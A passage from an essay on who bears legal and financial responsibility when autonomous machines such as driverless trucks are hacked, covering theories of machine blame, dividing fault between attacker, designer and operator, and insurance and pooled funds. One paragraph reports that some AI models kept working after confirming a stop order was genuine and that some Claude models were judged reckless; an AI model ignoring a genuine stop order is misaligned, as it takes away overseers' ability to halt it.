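Matthias's and Sparrow's accounts of responsibility both support the view that a hacked machine is not responsible for its actions. Matthias requires control, which a machine lacks when an attacker hides the facts from it with false readings or prevents it from deciding freely by giving it new goals. Sparrow contrasts an autonomous agent with one whose actions are determined by "the ends of others", which fairly describes a hijacked robot.

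Hallevy's approach has more trouble here. An AI agent whose goals an intruder has rewritten may still gather facts, form a plan and carry it out, so it would meet his test for intent. Hallevy asked whether a machine infected with a virus could claim a defence like coercion or intoxication. English law suggests such a defence might fail. In *R v Kingston* (1994), a man who had assaulted a boy said a blackmailer had secretly drugged him beforehand. Britain's highest court held that this was no defence if he had still intended the assault. Duress is no defence to murder in English law either.

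Those rules are harsh even for people, but Kingston was at least the same person after the drug wore off. An intruder who replaces a robot's software may leave only the original system's body. Restoring a clean copy would then be a repair, and punishing the restored system for what the intruder's software did would make no sense.

These objections do not rule out a fund in the robot's name, because a fund, like insurance, can pay for an injury without anyone being found at fault, whether a bug or an intruder caused it. But the robot should not control the account, since anyone who hijacked the robot could empty it. Someone else would have to hold the money and pay claims under rules the robot could not change. Insurers already do this, so making the robot a legal person would add little.

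### Carrying on after signs of tampering

A driver who falls asleep at the wheel is not in control when the car crashes, but we blame him for continuing to drive when he felt drowsy. Perhaps a machine could be at fault in the same way if it detected signs of tampering and kept operating when it could have stopped safely. This would not apply if a hacker had first disabled the tampering check, because the machine would have had no warning.

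Finding a sign of tampering is also different from knowing about it. Suppose a check catches 95% of real intrusions, gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy machines, and runs on a fleet in which one machine in 1,000 is compromised. The chance that an alarm is genuine is:

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

Carrying on after an alarm would be the right choice about 10 times out of 11. The machine should still stop if carrying on while compromised would do more than about 10.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. The decision is easy for a robot arm beside a worker and harder for a ventilator, which should alert a nurse and switch to a simpler backup.

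Some AI models have already ignored something like a warning. Some kept working after confirming that a stop order was genuine, and others were Claude models that Anthropic judged reckless. Nobody had tampered with these models, but Anthropic's judgment shows that people can compare a system's conduct with what a careful agent would have done with the same information.

Such a judgement is useful for deciding what to fix. It is moral blame only if the system could understand why the warning mattered, and nobody has shown that today's systems can. With today's systems, people are at fault. If a car detects that someone has altered its brake software and drives on at full speed, its designer either chose that response or failed to choose a better one. The owner shares the fault if the car displayed a warning and he told it to continue.

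## How a loss is divided between several parties, and who pays after a mass attack

After a serious hack, a court may find that the attacker, the designer and the operator share responsibility. It then has to decide how much each owes, and who covers the share of anyone who has disappeared or gone bankrupt.

Suppose somebody hacks a driverless truck and drives it into a motorist, who will need care for the rest of her life. Nobody identifies the attacker. The truck's designer knew about the flaw the attacker used and had released an update, but the haulage company running the truck had not installed it. A dispatcher saw the truck swerve and sent a remote stop command, which never arrived because it travelled over the network the attacker had hacked. The motorist's loss is $10 million. A court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the attacker, 30% to the designer and 20% to the haulage company.

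### What the victim collects

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The motorist collects $3 million from the designer and $2 million from the haulage company, but does not recover the attacker's $5 million share.

Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full $10 million from either company, and whichever pays can usually demand a contribution from the other. If the companies split the attacker's $5 million share in proportion to their own, the designer takes on another $3 million and the haulage company another $2 million, bringing their totals to $6 million and $4 million.

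American states disagree about which rule to use. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), which the law firm updated in June 2026, seven states apply joint and several liability in full and 14 have only several liability. The other 29 mix the two. In Texas, for example, a careless defendant normally owes the whole loss only if it is more than 50% responsible. In California, each defendant can owe all of the financial loss but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If $6 million of the motorist's loss is financial, the results are:

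| Rule | Motorist collects | Designer bears | Haulage company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Joint and several only above 50% (Texas) | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Joint and several for financial loss only (California) | $8 million | $4.8 million | $3.2 million |
| Joint and several, with contribution | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
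| Joint and several, no contribution, designer sued alone (Alabama) | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |

This assumes that the companies can pay. Federal law requires most interstate trucking firms to carry only $750,000 of liability insurance. If the haulage company has that and no other assets, the motorist collects $3.75 million under several liability. Under joint and several liability she still collects the full $10 million, but the designer, which the court found only 30% responsible, pays $9.25 million of it.

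Companies understandably call that unfair, but the 30% measures the designer's blame relative to the others, not how much of the injury it caused. If the designer had fixed the flaw before selling the truck, this attack would have failed and the motorist would have lost nothing. Somebody has to bear the missing shares, and she is the only one who did nothing wrong. If she had been partly at fault, one option listed by the American Law Institute (2000) would spread the missing shares over all the remaining parties, including her.

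In the EU and Britain, the victim depends less on these percentages. Under the EU's new product liability directive, the motorist could claim the whole $10 million from the designer if the truck was defective. In Britain, the truck's insurer would pay her first, if the law covers a vehicle that a hacker is steering. If the haulage company went bankrupt, the designer would bear the loss in the EU, while in Britain the insurer would bear whatever it could not recover from the designer.

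### Whether an attacker should get a share

Under several liability, the motorist faces a shortfall only because the court gave the attacker a share of the responsibility. Bublick (2003) explains in *The End Game of Tort Reform* that American courts traditionally refused to divide responsibility between deliberate and careless wrongdoers, but a growing minority of states had begun to do so.

One of Bublick's cases shows how much the division of a loss can matter. Brandon Teena reported a rape to a county sheriff's department in Nebraska. The department made no effort to arrest the rapists, who killed him within the week. The trial court found the county negligent but assigned 85% of the $80,000 award for non-financial harm to the murderers, so the county owed only about $17,000 of the roughly $86,000 in total damages. Nebraska's Supreme Court reversed that division.

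If the court in the truck case assigned 85% of the fault to the attacker and kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions, the motorist would collect only $1.5 million under several liability. The careless companies would pay less when the attacker's conduct was worse.

Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* on dividing liability, a party that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The designer would then owe up to $8 million and the haulage company up to $7 million, but the motorist could not collect more than $10 million in total.

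Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee do not let careless defendants reduce their liability by pointing to a crime they should have guarded against. Indiana's Supreme Court rejected this rule in a case over a killing at a motel (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, 2013). Indiana's statute required juries to consider intentional acts and had abolished joint and several liability. It also gave the motel owner no right to recover the killer's share from the killer. The court noted that a jury could still assign more fault to a careless owner than to a criminal.

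Georgia has gone further in favour of defendants. A 2025 law on crimes at business premises requires juries to assign a reasonable share of the fault to the criminal, and Mondaq's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* reports that the law presumes the criminal bears most of it. The law doesn't cover truck design, but a warehouse owner might try to rely on it after a robot attack.

Under Section 14, a defendant owes the attacker's share only if it failed to guard specifically against deliberate harm, and this limit could matter for failsafes. Bublick describes a driver who deliberately rams a car whose defective airbag then fails to inflate. The airbag's maker would not owe the attacker's share, because the airbag was there for crashes in general. If the same car had slid on ice into a tree, the maker could have owed the whole loss. The truck's designer could similarly argue that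 a remote stop is mainly for breakdowns, and that putting it on a shared network was ordinary carelessness. It would have a much weaker argument about the known security flaw, because the only reason to fix it was to keep attackers out.

Section 14 is the better rule for hacks. A login check exists to stop intruders, so a company that leaves it out should not pay less because an intruder got in.

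### The records that decide the shares

To set these percentages sensibly, the court has to answer four questions, mostly from the companies' own records.

| Question | Useful records | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a hack or a fault? | The truck's commands, sensor data and a copy of its software | Designer and haulage company |
| When did the designer learn of the flaw? | Researchers' emails and internal bug reports | Designer |
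| Why was the update missing? | Update notices, and a log of who postponed it | Designer and haulage company |
| Why did the stop fail? | Dispatch, network and vehicle logs | Haulage company and network provider |

An ordinary crash recorder keeps only the last few seconds before impact, but an intruder may have entered the system weeks earlier. An intruder who controls the truck may also be able to delete its logs. A safer design would send copies to a separate computer that can add records but not change old ones, and sign each entry so investigators could detect forgeries. The log should not depend on the network it monitors, for the same reason that the remote stop should not.

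Companies have reasons not to investigate losses closely. *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Anderson, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) summarises a 2017 workshop whose participants agreed that insurers need vehicle data and expected carmakers with powerful brands to hesitate before admitting fault. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, note that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed reports because victims' lawyers could obtain them and use them against the policyholder.

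Missing evidence harms victims most under several liability. If nobody can prove that the designer knew about the flaw, the court might shift 20 percentage points of fault from the designer to the attacker, and the motorist would lose another $2 million. Under joint and several liability, she would still collect the full $10 million as long as some fault remained with a company that could pay, and the dispute would be mainly between the companies.

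### RAND's study and what has happened since

The best-known American study of these questions comes from RAND. Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019), in *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, applied existing law to four invented attacks:

- A hacker disables a car and demands a ransom from its owner.
- A hacker takes over an officer's car on a military base and steers it into a parked jet.
- Hackers manipulate networked traffic lights and cause crashes.
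- Malware planted in a rental car spreads to the company's other computers and steals customers' card details.

The study concluded that existing law is flexible enough for small and medium attacks. Makers of vehicles, parts and software could all be liable, as could an owner who rejected an important update. Liability would depend heavily on whether anyone had exploited the same weakness before. The traffic lights are a harder case, because state and local governments are often immune from lawsuits while they adapt roads for driverless vehicles. These conclusions are careful predictions, as no judge has ruled on the study's scenarios.

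Courts have since applied ordinary rules in some similar cases. The Hyundai and Kia litigation supports RAND's point about known weaknesses. In August 2025 a Florida jury found a driver using Tesla's Autopilot 67% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, and said it would appeal. The case shows that a jury can divide a loss between a person and the maker of an automated system, though no hacker was involved. No court appears to have done so yet for a hacked driverless vehicle.

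Insurance has changed more. Stanley, Grisé and Anderson's follow-up for RAND, *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance* (2020), drew on interviews with 43 experts and found that the American car insurance system should be able to adapt, though manufacturers may need much larger policies. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) cites a calculation that assumes manufacturers own every car and carry $1 million of cover. Average premiums would then double or triple if the crash rate stayed the same, and would fall only if crashes dropped by slightly more than half.

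Many insurers are withdrawing from covering AI risks outside motor insurance. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies by April 2026. Some companies see a business opportunity instead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) forecasts that cover for AI agents and cybersecurity will grow as traditional car insurance declines.

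### When one attack hits a whole fleet

RAND's researchers were much less confident about large attacks, which they thought could bankrupt companies and exceed what insurers could pay. These losses are hard to cover because they happen at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 trucks, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of a crash that costs $1 million. The insurer expects ten crashes a year, costing $10 million, and could cover them by charging $100 per truck per year. If the crashes are independent, a year with more than 25 of them will occur less than once in 50,000 years.

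Now suppose that the only risk is a flaw all the trucks share, with a one in 10,000 chance each year that an attacker uses it to crash all of them. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, which a premium of $100 per truck would cover, but the insurer would owe $100 billion if the attack happened. Even if only 5% of the trucks crashed, it would owe $5 billion, or 500 years of premiums.

Insurers normally limit the risk of many claims at once by covering customers in different places and industries, so that one hurricane cannot hit them all. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that this works badly for cyberattacks, because companies everywhere use the same few operating systems and cloud providers. AI has the same problem, since many businesses rely on a handful of models.

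Insurers have responded by limiting the cover they sell and excluding some of the largest risks, including attacks by foreign states. Older war exclusions worked poorly. After the NotPetya malware of 2017, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike" action. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the insurers still in the case later settled. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, now requires stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

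Under these clauses, a large payout can depend on who the attacker was. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a company hit by an unidentified hacker may be better off than one whose government quickly blames a foreign state.

If insurance runs out, victims depend on the companies' own assets. A designer with $2 billion in assets and insurance could pay only 40% of a $5 billion loss. Its owners would lose no more if the attack cost $50 billion, so liability gives them no incentive to prevent the extra harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes using punitive damages to restore that incentive.

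When a smaller accident happens, a court could use punitive damages to charge the company for the disaster it risked. Suppose each $1 million accident had a one in 1,000 chance of being a $20 billion disaster instead, and the company could pay only $2 billion. The company could not pay the other $18 billion, so the court would add one-thousandth of that, $18 million, to the damages in each small case. American courts would probably resist, because punitive damages usually require more than carelessness and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation.

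### Funds, reinsurance and pooled liability

Channon and Marson propose two arrangements for Britain, depending on the size of the loss rather than how many vehicles are affected. For attacks that cause smaller losses, they would extend the work of the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers and is funded by a levy on insurers. The government would initially cover any shortfall. A £100 million loss would come to a little over £3 for each of Britain's roughly 31 million vehicles.

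One proposal for very expensive attacks is a reinsurance pool, which would take over part of insurers' risk. A possible model is Pool Re, which Britain set up in 1993 after terrorist bombings had driven reinsurers out of the market. If Pool Re runs out of money, the government lends it more. It already covers damage to commercial property from cyberterrorism, but not injuries, so it would not help someone hit by a hijacked truck.

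Their other model, Flood Re, subsidises flood insurance for homes at high risk. Critics say it gives people too little reason to reduce that risk and has no convincing plan for when it ends after about 25 years. Channon and Marson reply that carmakers control their software far more than homeowners control the weather, and that insurers in a vehicle scheme should have to charge less for safer systems. Such discounts would help, but a fund that spares manufacturers the cost of bad security would still weaken their incentive to improve it. The fund should pay victims promptly and then recover the money from any company whose carelessness made the attack possible.

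Winkelman and colleagues suggest that American policymakers consider a government backstop, and compare the problem to terrorism insurance after 11 September 2001. Under the current terrorism programme, once a certified attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses, each insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its annual premiums in the lines covered. The government pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall limit of $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $5 billion in claims would pay $1.16 billion, and the government $3.84 billion.

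Congress could not apply this programme to driverless trucks without changing it. The programme covers only attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, which might exclude an attack by criminals seeking a ransom. Congress also removed commercial motor insurance from the programme in 2005.

The nuclear industry relies more on its own money. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large American reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened, for a total of up to about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about each other's safety, and since 1979 they have inspected one another through an industry body.

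A similar pool could suit AI developers, since only a few companies make the most capable models. If ten of them each agreed to pay $2 billion after a disaster at any one of them, $20 billion would be available. But a careful company would object to guaranteeing a reckless rival, and a pool of American companies would leave out foreign developers and people running stolen models. The nuclear scheme caps the industry's liability, so if damages exceeded the cap, victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

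### Whether liability or insurance makes machines safer

In theory, liability should make designers more careful. Suppose the truck's designer could remove the flaw for $400,000, and the chance of a $10 million attack is 10%. Under several liability, the designer expects to pay 10% of $3 million, or $300,000, so leaving the flaw in place saves it money. Under joint and several liability, it expects to pay $600,000, so it should fix the flaw. Real companies know these numbers much less precisely, and the evidence on whether they respond this way is mixed.

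Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and Schwarcz and Wolff think it has largely failed to improve security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Most insurers instead set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not how well. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules imposed in advance are likely to change AI companies' behaviour much.

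Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a counterexample. Nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, a standard precaution. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to fire insurance in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. All three have ties to a company that insures AI, so they have an interest in the answer. Hacking is also harder to insure against than fire, because attackers study defences and look for ways around them.

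A 1994 American law created an unusually good test of liability by protecting makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that planes had fewer accidents after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer expect to sue the maker. This supports leaving some of the loss with operators. But it is little evidence of how liability affects new designs, and makers of autonomous systems can often update their products remotely, which makers of old planes could not do.

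Better data would help settle the dispute. Regulators could require companies to report hacks and near misses, including which software version the machine was running, whether its failsafe worked and how long the maker took to fix the flaw. Insurers could publish, without naming customers, which precautions earned discounts and how many claims followed. Researchers could then compare states that changed their liability rules with states that did not.

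While hacks of physical machines remain rare, counting accidents alone will not be enough to show whether a new rule works. A drop from ten hacks a year to seven could easily be luck. The time companies take to fix a known flaw is a more useful early measure, because researchers report thousands of flaws every year. Even with this measure, comparing places with and without the rule will be difficult if makers ship the same software everywhere, since a strict rule in one place could also make machines safer elsewhere.
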